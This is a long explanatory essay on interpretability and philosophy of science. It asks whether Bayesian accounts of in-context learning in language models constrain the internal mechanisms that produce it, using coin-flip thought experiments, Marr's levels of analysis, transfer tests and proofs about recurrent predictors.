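# Whether Bayesian descriptions of in-context learning constrain the circuits that produce it

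## In-context learning, its Bayesian description, and levels of explanation

In-context learning occurs when a model infers a task from examples or other text in its prompt and performs it without any change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights stay fixed after training, so whatever the model picks up from a prompt exists only in its temporary internal activity. Researchers usually contrast this with in-weights learning, where a model acquires an ability because training changed its weights. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) draws the same contrast. In-context learning drew wide attention in 2020 with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that could perform new tasks from a handful of examples.

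*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes a prompt that states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish", although the prompt never says that the task is to give nationalities and "a physicist" would also be grammatical.

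The predictions of such models often resemble those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, who starts with a probability for each possible task, updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule as examples come in, and averages the tasks' predictions, weighted by the updated probabilities. Whether this resemblance in outputs constrains the computation inside the network depends on what kind of description a Bayesian description is.

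### The latent-task picture

Xie and colleagues traced in-context learning to the text on which models train. The content of a document tends to follow a pattern. A short biography, for example, tends to run from name to nationality to occupation, while a recipe follows a different pattern. In their model of pretraining (the long first phase of training, on a large body of text), each document is generated in two steps. First, a latent task θ, which they call a concept, is drawn at random. Then a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between unseen states and emits a symbol from each, generates the words. θ sets the probability of each move between states.

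Good prediction of the next word in such a document has to allow for the θ behind it, and a prompt full of examples calls for the same inference. With c for the context and y for the next output,

P(y | c) = Σ_θ P(θ | c) · P(y | θ, c).

The factor P(θ | c) is the posterior, the probability of each latent task given the context. The left-hand side is the posterior predictive, which is the average of the latent tasks' predictions weighted by the posterior. For a continuous range of tasks, an integral replaces the sum.

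Prompts differ from natural documents, since no real biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the average can still settle on the right task. Their proof compares each rival task with the true one using r, the average log-likelihood ratio per example. After n examples, the rival's weight relative to the true task carries a factor exp(n·r), so if r tends to a negative number, that relative weight shrinks exponentially. This happens when the examples distinguish the true task from each rival by more than the error that the unnatural transitions between examples introduce.

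The proof assumes that the model fits the pretraining distribution exactly, and the rest of the argument concerns only that distribution. In the accompanying experiments, on synthetic data generated in the same way, in-context learning appeared both in transformers and in LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence step by step into a memory of fixed size. Larger models also learned better in context than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, a difference that a theory of the distribution alone cannot explain.

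Later accounts use the same formula but change what goes into it. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) averages over two whole predictors, one that memorises the training tasks and one that generalises beyond them. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes transformer behaviour with four versions of the Bayesian predictor, which differ in their prior over tasks and in the statistic they compute from the sequence.

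### Why log loss leads to the posterior predictive

There is a general reason to expect some resemblance, and it lies in the training objective. Language models train on log loss: if the model gave probability q to the output that actually came next, its loss is −log q. Suppose that tasks come from a prior P(θ) and that each task generates contexts and outputs. Fix one context c. Let p(y) stand for P(y | c), the frequency with which y follows c across all tasks, and let q(y) be the predictor's answer. The expected loss at c splits in two:

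−Σ_y p(y) log q(y) = −Σ_y p(y) log p(y) + Σ_y p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)].

The first term does not depend on q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p. Since log x is never more than x − 1, this divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. The expected log loss is therefore lowest when q is P(y | c). This holds for every context that can occur, and by the law of total probability, P(y | c) equals the sum over θ given above. So the predictor with the lowest expected log loss is the posterior predictive.

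Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, credit the theorem to Aitchison (1975). Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, applied it to networks with memory.

The latent task θ appears in the proof only after the loss has been minimised. Training rewards the right probability for each output, and the sum over tasks is one way of writing that probability. A predictor that computes the same probability another way has exactly the same loss. For example, the training procedure of Ortega and colleagues computes the loss from sampled sequences alone, without giving the network the θ that produced them. The theorem therefore specifies the function that minimises the loss but not the mechanism that computes it. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, accordingly call the result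 "architecture-agnostic".

The result is limited even as a claim about the function. "Bayes-optimal" means that no predictor achieves a lower expected loss for a declared prior (*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, 2026), so a different mix of training tasks gives a different optimal function. Contexts that never occur under the training distribution add nothing to the expected loss, so the theorem does not constrain the predictor's output on them. A real network may also miss the optimum. Binz and colleagues note that the network must be flexible enough to express the posterior predictive and that optimisation must then find it. They knew of no theorem that guarantees optimisation will succeed, though in practice networks trained this way often come close.

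### The parts of a transformer

Most of the evidence on mechanism comes from transformers, the architecture of nearly all large language models. The standard vocabulary for describing their internal workings goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

A transformer turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a vector. This vector starts the residual stream, a running sum kept at each token position. The stream itself does no processing. Each layer reads from it and adds its output to it, so later layers can use the outputs of earlier ones. A final matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token, and these scores are then converted into probabilities.

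Attention heads move information between positions. A head first turns the vector at each position into a "value" vector. It then takes a weighted average of the values at the positions it can read, which in a language model are the current position and those before it. The weights depend on how well a "query" computed at the current position matches a "key" computed at each position being read. Another matrix maps the average back into the residual stream at the current position. Each attention layer has several heads, which run in parallel and add their results independently. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer then applies a nonlinear transformation to each position separately.

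A circuit is a set of such components that together produce a given behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a circuit as linking features (hypothesised variables that the model uses) through components and the paths of the residual stream. The search for circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

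### Levels of explanation

In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr proposed that one can explain an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level describes the problem the system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps by which the system reaches or approximates that solution. The implementation level describes how those representations and steps are physically realised. Marr used bird flight as an illustration. Aerodynamics explains why a wing of a certain shape gives lift, and an account of feathers, muscles and bones explains how a bird produces that lift.

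*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to language models. It places the training objective and Bayesian benchmarks at the computational level, and artificial neurons and circuits at the implementation level. The algorithmic level lies between them. The dispute over in-context learning is mostly about what procedure a given circuit carries out, which is a question at the algorithmic level.

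An account at one level usually leaves several options open at the level below. This is multiple realizability, the fact that many different mechanisms can produce one input-output function. Marr's own example of a cash register serves well here. Arithmetic explains why the order of the shopping does not affect the total. But one register may add each price as it comes, and another may keep the whole list and add it up at the end, and arithmetic is equally true of both. (How independent the levels really are is something philosophers dispute.)

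Bayes' rule can sit at either of the upper two levels, which causes much of the confusion. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) point out that the rule can specify the best solution to an inductive problem or be proposed as the procedure someone follows to solve it. They warn that people are tempted to infer a Bayesian process from behaviour consistent with Bayesian inference, when quite different machinery could approximate the same solution. The field's vocabulary adds to the confusion. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* calls its four predictors "algorithms", but each is defined by an integral with a certain prior and statistic, and an integral can be evaluated in many ways.

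### One coin, four machines

A coin has an unknown bias θ, its probability of landing heads, and every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. It comes up heads three times and tails once. What is the probability that the next flip is heads?

Each bias θ gives the observed flips a probability of θ³(1 − θ), so with a uniform prior the posterior is proportional to that expression. The posterior predictive is the average of θ under this posterior:

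∫θ⁴(1 − θ)dθ / ∫θ³(1 − θ)dθ = (1/30) / (1/20) = 4/6.

In general, after k heads in n flips, the predicted probability of heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2), and the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) works through the derivation. The answer in the example is lower than the observed frequency of 3/4 because the uniform prior acts like two extra flips, one heads and one tails. Predicting 3/4 instead would raise the expected loss by about 0.017 nats (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms).

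Now take four machines that all give this answer.

The grid machine holds 101 candidate biases, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, each with a probability. After every flip, it multiplies each probability by the chance of that outcome given that bias, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. To predict the next flip, it multiplies each bias by its probability and adds the results. The prediction is 0.6666, less than 0.0001 below 4/6, and a finer grid makes the difference smaller.

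The counter machine stores the number of heads and tails so far, here 3 and 1. It calculates the probability that the next flip is heads by adding one to the number of heads and dividing by the total number of flips plus two. Ortega and colleagues draw this predictor as a diagram of states joined by arrows, in which a head followed by a tail leads to the same state as a tail followed by a head.

The list machine stores every flip in order and does nothing else until it is asked for a prediction. Then it adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the list and averages the entries, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. If four of the six entries are heads, it predicts heads with probability 4/6.

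The table machine contains a precomputed entry for every possible sequence of up to ten flips, 2,047 in all including the empty sequence. Each time, the machine receives the whole sequence, finds the matching row and outputs the number there. Between flips it keeps only its last answer.

Agarwal and colleagues call a model "functionally Bayesian" if the uncertainty of its predictions matches that of the exact posterior at every position. All four machines meet this standard for up to ten flips, though the grid machine matches only to within a rounding error. At the eleventh flip, the table machine has no row for the next prediction, while the counter machine can still make one. Ku and colleagues note more generally that departures from the ideal are often the best clue to the algorithm.

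Matching predictions over a short sequence of flips do not even determine which prior a Bayesian machine uses. Suppose a grid machine has only three candidate biases, of about 0.113, 0.5 and 0.887, with prior probabilities 5/18, 8/18 and 5/18. This prior has the same first five moments as the uniform prior over all biases from 0 to 1, so the two give identical predictions for each of the first five flips, whatever the earlier outcomes. Their predictions first differ at the sixth flip.

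### Three claims about the inside

People who call a network Bayesian may be making any of three claims about how it works inside, each stronger than the one before. The informational claim is that the network's state keeps enough information to recover the posterior. The representational claim adds that the network encodes the posterior in a form that later computation uses. The algorithmic claim is that the circuit itself updates a posterior and averages predictions over it. The comparison below shows which claims hold for each of the four machines, based on what it keeps between flips.

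| Machine | What it keeps after 3 heads and 1 tail | Informational claim | Representational claim | Algorithmic claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 101 probabilities | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Counters | The numbers 3 and 1 | Holds | Holds, in compressed form | Fails |
| List | The four flips in order | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Table | The number 4/6 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The table machine fails even the weakest claim because one prediction does not determine a posterior. The right prediction is 2/3 after a single head and also after three heads and a tail (4/6), but another head should raise the first to 3/4 and the second only to 5/7. Experimenters who see only outputs face the same limit. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) ask seven language models to predict the next flip of such a coin. They note that the single probability a model returns does not reveal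 its full posterior over the bias, so they can compare only means.

The list machine has all the information needed to compute the posterior, but no part of it does so. The distinction between having information and using it has a long history in interpretability. Barez and colleagues recall that researchers, mostly between 2016 and 2019, compiled an extensive catalogue of what a fitted classifier could extract from a network's activations. They urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information.

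The counter machine is the contentious case, but on the definition above its two counters represent the posterior. They determine the posterior completely, they are the same whenever the posterior is the same, and the output step reads them. Changing the first counter from 3 to 4 changes the prediction to 5/7, as it should for a posterior based on four heads and one tail. The list differs between two orderings of the same flips, even though the posterior is the same. Someone could object that the counters are about past flips and not about the coin, and a reader who wants explicit probabilities for explicit biases will disagree that they represent the posterior.

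The firmer reason the algorithmic claim fails for the counters is that the machine never averages over biases. Adding one to a counter does amount to a Bayesian update of a Beta distribution, but the formula (k + 1)/(n + 2) already contains the result of the integral over biases. Whoever derived the formula did the averaging, as did whoever filled in the table. Training could do this averaging for a network. Ortega and colleagues say that networks trained on many tasks behave "as if" they had a probabilistic model, without computing the Bayesian updates explicitly, and Binz and colleagues note that such a network never needs to calculate the exact posterior. Gupta and colleagues ask whether the pretrained language models in their coin experiments make predictions in a Bayesian way, and explicitly do not claim that the models are Bayesian internally.

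These verdicts are less clear for a transformer, because it can resemble two of the machines at once. Its attention heads can reach back to every earlier flip, so the network as a whole is a kind of list machine, and the informational claim is almost trivially true of it. But an attention head at the last position that attends equally to all the flips writes the proportion of flips that landed heads, 3/4, into the residual stream there. If some other component supplies the number of flips, that position now holds the equivalent of the two counters, and an MLP layer can turn them into a prediction. The MLP layer needs the number of flips because a proportion of 3/4 should give a prediction of 4/6 after four flips but 7/10 after eight. Whether the informational or the representational claim holds can therefore depend on which layer and position one examines.

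## Philosophical arguments on whether a computational description limits the mechanism

The same Bayesian description fits all four coin machines, although they work differently inside. It rules out mechanisms that would make different predictions, but philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether it limits the mechanism any further. They have argued mostly about brains, which perform close to the Bayesian optimum in many perceptual tasks. Defenders of autonomy hold that a computational-level theory leaves the mechanism open. Others think it guides the search for an algorithm without implying a particular one. Realists hold that if a Bayesian model explains behaviour, its priors and posteriors correspond to states inside the system.

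### Autonomy and instrumentalism

Colombo and Seriès, in *Bayes in the Brain*, defend an instrumentalist view of Bayesian models in neuroscience. They argue that the models are tools for predicting and organising data, and that a good model need not correspond to any part of the brain. Their main example is a 2002 experiment in which Marc Ernst and Martin Banks asked people to judge which of two ridges was taller, by touch, by sight or by both. Ernst and Banks measured the variance of the judgements with each sense alone and used it to predict the variance with both. If the noise in the two senses is independent and Gaussian and the prior is flat, the best estimate weights each sense by the inverse of its variance. With variances of 4 for touch and 1 for vision, for example, vision gets four fifths of the weight and the combined variance is 0.8. The variances Ernst and Banks measured when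 people used both senses were very close to their predictions.

Colombo and Seriès deny that this shows the brain doing the calculation, because the experiment compares performance with a benchmark and includes no data on how the brain acquires or transforms the information. They add that modellers usually choose the prior and the cost of errors for mathematical convenience, without evidence that the brain uses them. This second reason is weaker for small transformers trained on synthetic tasks, since the researchers wrote the task distribution and know its prior exactly. The first reason still applies fully, because comparing a network's outputs with the posterior predictive is also a comparison with a benchmark.

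*The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain* (Love, 2015) describes a drawback of autonomy. A theorist who considers only the environment and the optimal response discards evidence from physiology, brain imaging and reaction times. When the optimal model fails, the theorist can revise the assumed environment or goal until some optimal model fits. Love would instead start from an algorithmic model, which specifies particular representations and processes, and compare it with both the optimum and the brain. In one study, Love and collaborators fitted a model of category learning to people's choices and calculated its internal measures of recognition and error correction on every trial. Activity in the medial temporal lobes correlated with those measures.

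The same strategy is easier to apply to a transformer, because all of its activations are open to inspection. A researcher can take a quantity from a candidate algorithm, such as a running count of heads, and look for it in the activations. So the instrumentalists seem right to be cautious about what a match in outputs establishes, but that is no reason to study only the outputs.

### Guidance in the search for an algorithm

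In *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science*, Zednik and Jäkel give the computational description a more active role. They borrow Herbert Simon's view of scientific discovery as a search through too many hypotheses to test them all, so researchers need rules of thumb about where to look.

In their example, people sort bars into two equally common categories. Bars in category A average 10 cm and those in category B average 12 cm, both with a standard deviation of 1 cm. One way to make the fewest mistakes is to compute the posterior probability of each category and choose the larger. Another is to answer "A" for any bar shorter than 11 cm and "B" otherwise. The two procedures give the same answer for every bar.

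Researchers often propose that a system uses the same procedure they used to write down the optimal solution. Zednik and Jäkel call this the push-down heuristic. A theorist who wrote the solution with Bayes' rule will look for probabilities in the brain, while one who wrote it as a cut-off length will look for a stored length. The heuristic produces a hypothesis to test but no evidence for it, because the rival hypothesis predicts the same behaviour. Zednik and Jäkel therefore call it untenable to infer Bayesian machinery from optimal behaviour.

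A Bayesian description can still guide such a search. Zednik and Jäkel cite a 2010 study by Sanborn and colleagues, who used an optimal model of categorisation to identify and compare three algorithms that approximate it. The three differ in how the order of the examples affects their answers, and these departures from the optimal model helped to decide between them. Order effects in human data favoured a particle filter, an algorithm that keeps a small sample of hypotheses and revises it with each observation.

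Researchers also have to find out which function a system computes, and *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* (Bechtel and Shagrir, 2015) stresses the role of the environment in this task. Recordings from a brain network that controls eye movements showed that it turns signals for eye velocity into signals for eye position. Since a change in position is the integral of velocity over time, theorists quickly inferred that the network integrates, though how its neurons do so remained a separate question.

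Bechtel and Shagrir also point out that Marr wanted to characterise the function a system actually computes, even if in idealised form, whereas Bayesian models characterise the function it should compute, on the assumption that the system comes close. An optimal predictor can therefore mislead researchers searching for the mechanism wherever a network falls short of the optimum. Where the fit is good, the predictor can guide their search, as it did with transformers trained on hidden Markov models.

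Behaviour and an optimal model may still leave too many possible mechanisms. Cooper and Peebles (2015), in *Beyond Single-Level Accounts*, describe an experiment in which people learned to diagnose virtual patients by asking about their symptoms. A Bayesian model, a model based on learned associations and a model that tested one hypothesis after another could all reproduce the main effects, given suitable extra assumptions. These included low initial probabilities for the symptoms and a bias towards confirming evidence in the Bayesian model, and a memory that faded with time in the hypothesis-testing model.

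Cooper and Peebles conclude that explanation also requires a cognitive architecture, a theory of which subsystems the mind has and how they interact. Such a theory is a conjecture for the mind, but a transformer's basic architecture is known, and it considerably narrows the possible algorithms. The grid machine from the coin example revises its probabilities after every flip. A transformer with twelve layers cannot do this through a sequence of a hundred flips, because information can pass from one position to another only once per layer. It could reach the same posterior by pooling the evidence from all the flips at once. An LSTM reads the flips in order and could carry out the updates one at a time. The Bayesian description is the same for both networks, but the architecture makes one algorithm more plausible than the other.

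### Levels of analysis applied to language models

*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) applies Marr's levels of analysis to artificial neural networks, including language models. It suggests that each study state the level of its main claim. A claim at the computational level might be that a model can complete sentences grammatically. A claim at the algorithmic level might be that the model first finds the subject, then determines whether it is singular or plural, and then chooses a matching verb. A claim at the implementation level might be that a certain set of neurons encodes the subject's number.

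He and colleagues argue that the levels constrain one another. Knowing the function narrows the range of algorithms worth considering, and knowing the physical system limits which algorithms it could run. Their position is close to that of Zednik and Jäkel, but adds the constraint from the physical system. In their extended example, deception by AI systems, He and colleagues find that earlier research concentrated on implementation and left the computational level relatively unexplored. For in-context learning, by contrast, Xie and colleagues offered a precise computational account in 2021. He and colleagues, like Ku and colleagues, mainly make proposals about method, and neither paper measures how far a computational description narrows the search in a given model.

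### Realism about priors and posteriors

The philosopher Michael Rescorla has defended realism about Bayesian models of perception. On this view, a model's success is a reason to believe that the perceptual system has states that play, at least roughly, the roles of the prior and the posterior. Colombo and Seriès set out the general argument behind this kind of realism, known as the no-miracles argument. According to this argument, the success of Bayesian models in predicting performance in a wide range of tasks would be a miracle if nothing in the brain corresponded to the models.

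Colombo and Seriès reply that such arguments are controversial and that realism about current models of perception is premature. A more specific reply for trained networks is that training on log loss pushes a network towards the posterior predictive whatever its mechanism, so a Bayesian mechanism isn't needed to explain a good match on the training distribution. The realist argument would be stronger if the match extended to cases the network never trained on, where the training objective doesn't determine the output.

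Realists must also explain what it means for a model to correspond to a mechanism. Zednik, in *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science*, discusses a standard from David Kaplan and Carl Craver. The variables in the model must correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the mathematical dependencies between variables must correspond to causal relations. A model can leave things out and still meet this standard. A model of visual attention by Rajesh Rao, which Boccignone and Cordeschi describe in *Bayesian models and simulations in cognitive science*, suggests what this correspondence might look like. In Rao's network, the voltage across a neuron's membrane represents the logarithm of a posterior probability. The input current supplies the log-likelihood, and connections within the network supply the contribution of the prior. Rao built the network to match the equations,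 but in a trained transformer researchers would have to discover the match, and it might not be local to particular components. Colombo and Seriès allow that a brain could perform Bayesian inference as a whole even if no single stage of processing holds the prior or multiplies it by the likelihood. Failure to find an attention head that holds the prior would therefore not refute realism.

Xue and Rahnev, in *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*, propose the narrower, more testable claim that the algorithm explicitly applies Bayes' rule. The prior it uses may be wrong. They note that some forms of amortised inference, in which a system learns in advance to go directly from data to answer, would not count, even though their designers intended them as Bayesian at the computational level. Their hypothesis is close to the algorithmic claim about circuits, and a transformer that has learned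 a shortcut to the posterior predictive would not satisfy it. Xue and Rahnev recommend using simple tasks with many conditions to tell explicit from non-explicit models by behaviour. For example, crossing four priors with four reward schemes and four levels of visual contrast gives 64 conditions. If the two kinds of model still give identical outputs, further data are needed to decide between them.

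### The transfer test

Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, argued that near-optimal performance is a necessary but weak test of whether perception is Bayesian inference. They showed that an observer can combine cues almost optimally using a process quite different from Bayesian inference. Colombo and Seriès describe this observer as a look-up table trained by reinforcement. It can learn a good response to each situation from feedback without representing probabilities.

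Maloney and Mamassian proposed transfer criteria to distinguish such a table from a Bayesian observer. A Bayesian observer needs a prior, a likelihood and a cost function, and the criteria test whether an observer stores these separately. Observers first practise two tasks, each with its own prior, likelihood and costs, until they do both well. The experimenter then sets a new task that recombines these ingredients, for instance the prior of one task with the likelihood of the other, and compares the observers' responses before they have had much practice with the optimal ones. An observer who stores the ingredients separately can recombine them at once, while an observer who uses a table has no entry for the new combination and has to learn it.

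The bar task gives a numerical example of this. Let σ be the standard deviation of the lengths within each category, and let category B be r times as common as A. The log odds that a bar of length x belongs to B are 2(x − 11)/σ² + ln r. The best cut-off is where the log odds are zero, at 11 − (σ²/2) ln r. Suppose people practise the first three of the following four conditions and see the fourth only in the test.

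| | σ = 1 cm | σ = 2 cm |
|---|---|---|
| A and B equally common | 11.00 cm | 11.00 cm |
| B three times as common | 10.45 cm | 8.80 cm (not practised) |

Someone who had learned only the three practised cut-offs might reason that a common category B lowers the cut-off by 0.55 cm and answer 10.45 cm. A Bayesian observer would immediately answer 8.80 cm, because lengths that vary more are weaker evidence, so the prior counts for more. Similarly, if mistaking a B for an A is penalised three times as heavily as the opposite mistake, the cut-off moves exactly as if B were three times as common.

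People pass some versions of the test. *Decision-theoretic models of visual perception and action* (Maloney and Zhang, 2010) reviews an experiment by Hudson, Maloney and Landy in which people trained to reach a target at set times and then met four new payoff schemes. These gave five points for arriving in one time window and took away fifteen for arriving in another. Participants' timing was close to optimal, with no obvious trend of learning. The experimenters also simulated an observer that adjusts its timing after each error. It arrived at about the same average times, but in 17 of 20 cases its timing varied more than in training, whereas the participants' timing did not.

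People have done worse on other tests of transfer. Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, had people locate a hidden target using one of two learned priors and a cloud of dots. Partway through, they introduced a more widely scattered cloud, which a Bayesian observer would trust less. Participants did not give it significantly less weight than the medium cloud. Participants who were told how variable the two priors were did give it less weight, but remained far from the ideal. Lin, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Are we really Bayesian?*, trained people who came to combine priors and likelihoods in a Bayesian way, then paired a trained prior with a likelihood that had never accompanied it. Transfer to the new pairing was suboptimal.

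### What the test would look like for a network

Researchers could run the test on a transformer by starting each training sequence with two markers, one for the prior over latent tasks and one for how noisy the examples are. They would leave one pairing of markers out of training, then freeze the weights, present that pairing and compare the predictions with the exact posterior predictive. Short contexts would be the most informative, because the prior hardly matters when there are many examples. The third ingredient, cost, has no direct counterpart in a network that only predicts probabilities, but researchers could state payoffs in a prompt and ask a language model for a decision.

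Success on an unseen pairing would be stronger evidence than a match on the training distribution, which a network could achieve by memorising the trained pairings. But a network that has seen many pairings might interpolate between them without storing the prior separately, so the test needs a pairing for which simple interpolation gives the wrong answer, as it does in the bar task. Failure would be ambiguous too, because the network might compute a posterior for familiar pairings but be unable to read two markers it has never seen together.

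Even a clear success on this test would not establish the algorithmic claim. A machine that contained only the formula 11 − (σ²/2) ln r would choose the right cut-off in all four conditions of the bar task without computing a posterior for any bar. The list machine would also pass, although it keeps no posterior between flips. Given a prior equivalent to two imaginary heads and two imaginary tails, instead of one of each, it would add those to its list and correctly predict heads with probability 5/8 after three heads and a tail. Passing the test is evidence that the prior is available separately from the data, which is only part of what the representational claim requires.

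Researchers can also try to exchange the priors inside a network, which they cannot do with a person. They could run the network twice on the same three heads and one tail, once with the marker for the uniform prior and once with the marker for the stronger prior. They would then copy the activations they believe hold the prior from the second run into the first. If later layers use those activations as a prior, the predicted probability of heads should fall from 4/6 to 5/8, and after other sequences of flips it should change by the amount Bayes' rule gives.

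## What optimal prediction mathematically requires of a network's internal state

The philosophical arguments don't settle how far a Bayesian description limits the mechanism, but part of the answer can be proved for recurrent networks, such as LSTMs. If a recurrent network predicts optimally, its state must preserve every difference between contexts that could matter to a later prediction. This result comes close to the informational claim. The proof doesn't cover transformers, because they lack a property it relies on.

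### The proof for recurrent machines

A recurrent machine has a state s, an update rule F and a readout q. In state s, it predicts the next symbol with the distribution q(s), and reading the symbol x moves it to the state F(s, x). Suppose its expected log loss is as low as possible, which requires its predictions to be exactly right after every context that can occur. Take two such contexts, h and h′, that lead to the same state s.

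The machine predicts q(s) after both contexts and is right both times, so every symbol has the same probability after h as after h′. Let x be a symbol that can come next. After reading it, the machine is in state F(s, x) in both cases. The longer contexts hx and h′x therefore share a state too, and the same reasoning applies to them. By the chain rule,

P(x₁x₂…xₘ | h) = P(x₁ | h) · P(x₂ | hx₁) · … · P(xₘ | hx₁…xₘ₋₁),

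and every factor is the same for h′. So the two contexts give every possible future the same probability.

In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001) group contexts that give the same probabilities to all futures and call each group a causal state. The proof shows that all contexts leading to one machine state belong to one causal state, so there is a function g from the machine's states onto the causal states. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that the causal states are a minimal sufficient statistic, meaning that any other summary that predicts the whole future equally well determines the causal state. They worked with stationary processes with an infinite past, but the same grouping applies to finite contexts.

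Their theorem compares only summaries that predict futures of every length. A summary that is optimal for the next symbol alone can be coarser, because it can merge contexts that give the same distribution over the next symbol but differ later. A recurrent machine can't merge these contexts and still predict optimally at later steps, since merged contexts stay merged after every common continuation, as Feng and Meng (2026) note in *Recursive memory for prediction and generation*.

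In a three-bit sequence, let the first two bits be fair and independent, and let the third repeat the first. To predict this sequence optimally, a recurrent machine must keep the first bit in its state while predicting the second, even though the first bit doesn't help with that prediction. If it loses the first bit, it can only guess the third, with an expected log loss of one bit instead of zero.

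In the coin example too, the prediction should be the same after one head as after three heads and a tail. But the two predictions should differ if another head follows, so a recurrent machine needs different states for the two contexts. The table machine could work without them only because it received the whole sequence again for each prediction.

Updating a quantity can take far more memory than storing its current value. The number of ones among the last 1,000 bits fits into 10 bits, but to update it a machine must subtract the bit leaving the window, so it has to store the bits in the window. Feng and Meng studied a source in which each bit is a noisy copy of the one n steps earlier. They proved that tracking the count to within a fixed error takes memory proportional to n.

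### What the proof leaves open

Optimal prediction doesn't require a minimal state, because the function g can map several of the machine's states to the same causal state. The list machine, for example, keeps the order of the flips, which isn't needed for any future prediction, and keeping it doesn't raise the machine's loss.

Optimal prediction does not imply that a linear probe can read the causal state. A machine could store a coin's history as one number, 2ᵏ3ᵐ after k heads and m tails, by doubling it for each head and tripling it for each tail. This number determines both counts, so the machine can predict perfectly. But with no tails, zero to three heads give 1, 2, 4 and 8, and no linear function maps those to the head counts 0, 1, 2 and 3. More generally, any invertible recoding of the states gives the same predictions if the update rule and readout change to match. The network could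 therefore store the state as counts, probabilities, logarithms or in a format nobody has thought to look for.

Optimal prediction leaves the update rule open in much the same way. Because g must map the state F(s, x) to the causal state of the longer context, the machine's updates always agree with Bayes' rule when viewed through g. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) attributes to Ortega and colleagues the structural claim that trained networks perform Bayesian updates in roughly this sense, by tracking sufficient statistics. The counter machine also tracks sufficient statistics, but it never averages over biases, so the proof does not support the algorithmic claim.

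Even the informational claim needs one more condition, because g recovers the distribution over futures but not necessarily the posterior over latent tasks. Suppose each coin also has a colour that is unrelated to its bias and is given at the start of the sequence. An optimal predictor could discard the colour at once, although the posterior over latent tasks would still specify it. With a uniform prior, the posterior over the bias alone is a Beta distribution, which is determined by its mean and variance. The probabilities of the next two flips determine both, so an optimal recurrent machine must keep enough information to recover this posterior as long as at least two flips remain.

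### Machines that are only nearly optimal

Trained networks never reach the optimum exactly. Let p_H be the true distribution of the next symbol after context H, Z the machine's state, p̄_Z the average of p_H over all contexts that lead to Z, and q_Z the machine's prediction. Feng and Meng show that the expected excess log loss splits into two parts:

E[D(p_H ‖ p̄_Z)] + E[D(p̄_Z ‖ q_Z)],

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The part with p_H measures the information about the next symbol that the state has lost, and the part with q_Z measures how badly the readout uses what remains. Neither can be negative, so a small excess loss means that the state has lost little. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) uses the same split to bound what an attention layer's summary of the context can lose.

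This bound is on average loss, though, so ignoring a distinction that rarely matters adds almost nothing to the loss. If the third bit repeated the first with probability 0.51 instead of always, a machine that didn't store the first bit would have an average loss only 0.0003 bits above the optimum. A network within 0.001 bits of the optimum might therefore store no information about the first bit.

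In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) derives a similar trade-off for agents that choose between bets. If one bet wins with probability 1/2 + m and the other with probability 1/2 − m, an agent that picks the worse one with probability w falls short of the best success rate by a fraction w · 4m/(1 + 2m). An agent that falls short by 2% picks the worse bet at most 3% of the time when the odds are 75 to 25, but up to 51% of the time when they are 51 to 49. Nayebi proves that low average regret forces an agent to have belief-like memory, but only for the distinctions that its tasks test.

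In many hidden Markov models, small errors in the state also fade. Feng and Meng describe an alarm that depends on an unseen regime. The regime persists with probability 0.8 at each step, and the alarm sounds with probability 0.9 in one regime and 0.1 in the other. If two observers initially give the high-alarm regime probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and both then observe an alarm, silence and another alarm, their probabilities for that regime at the next step are about 0.67 and 0.71. Because early differences fade in this way, a state of order log(1/ε) bits is enough to predict any future event to accuracy ε, however far ahead. A nearly optimal machine can therefore use a finite set of rounded beliefs, even where exact prediction might need infinitely many.

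### Why the argument weakens for transformers

The step in the proof from hx to h′x fails for a transformer. Even if the vectors at one position are the same for two contexts, a later position can still tell the contexts apart by attending further back.

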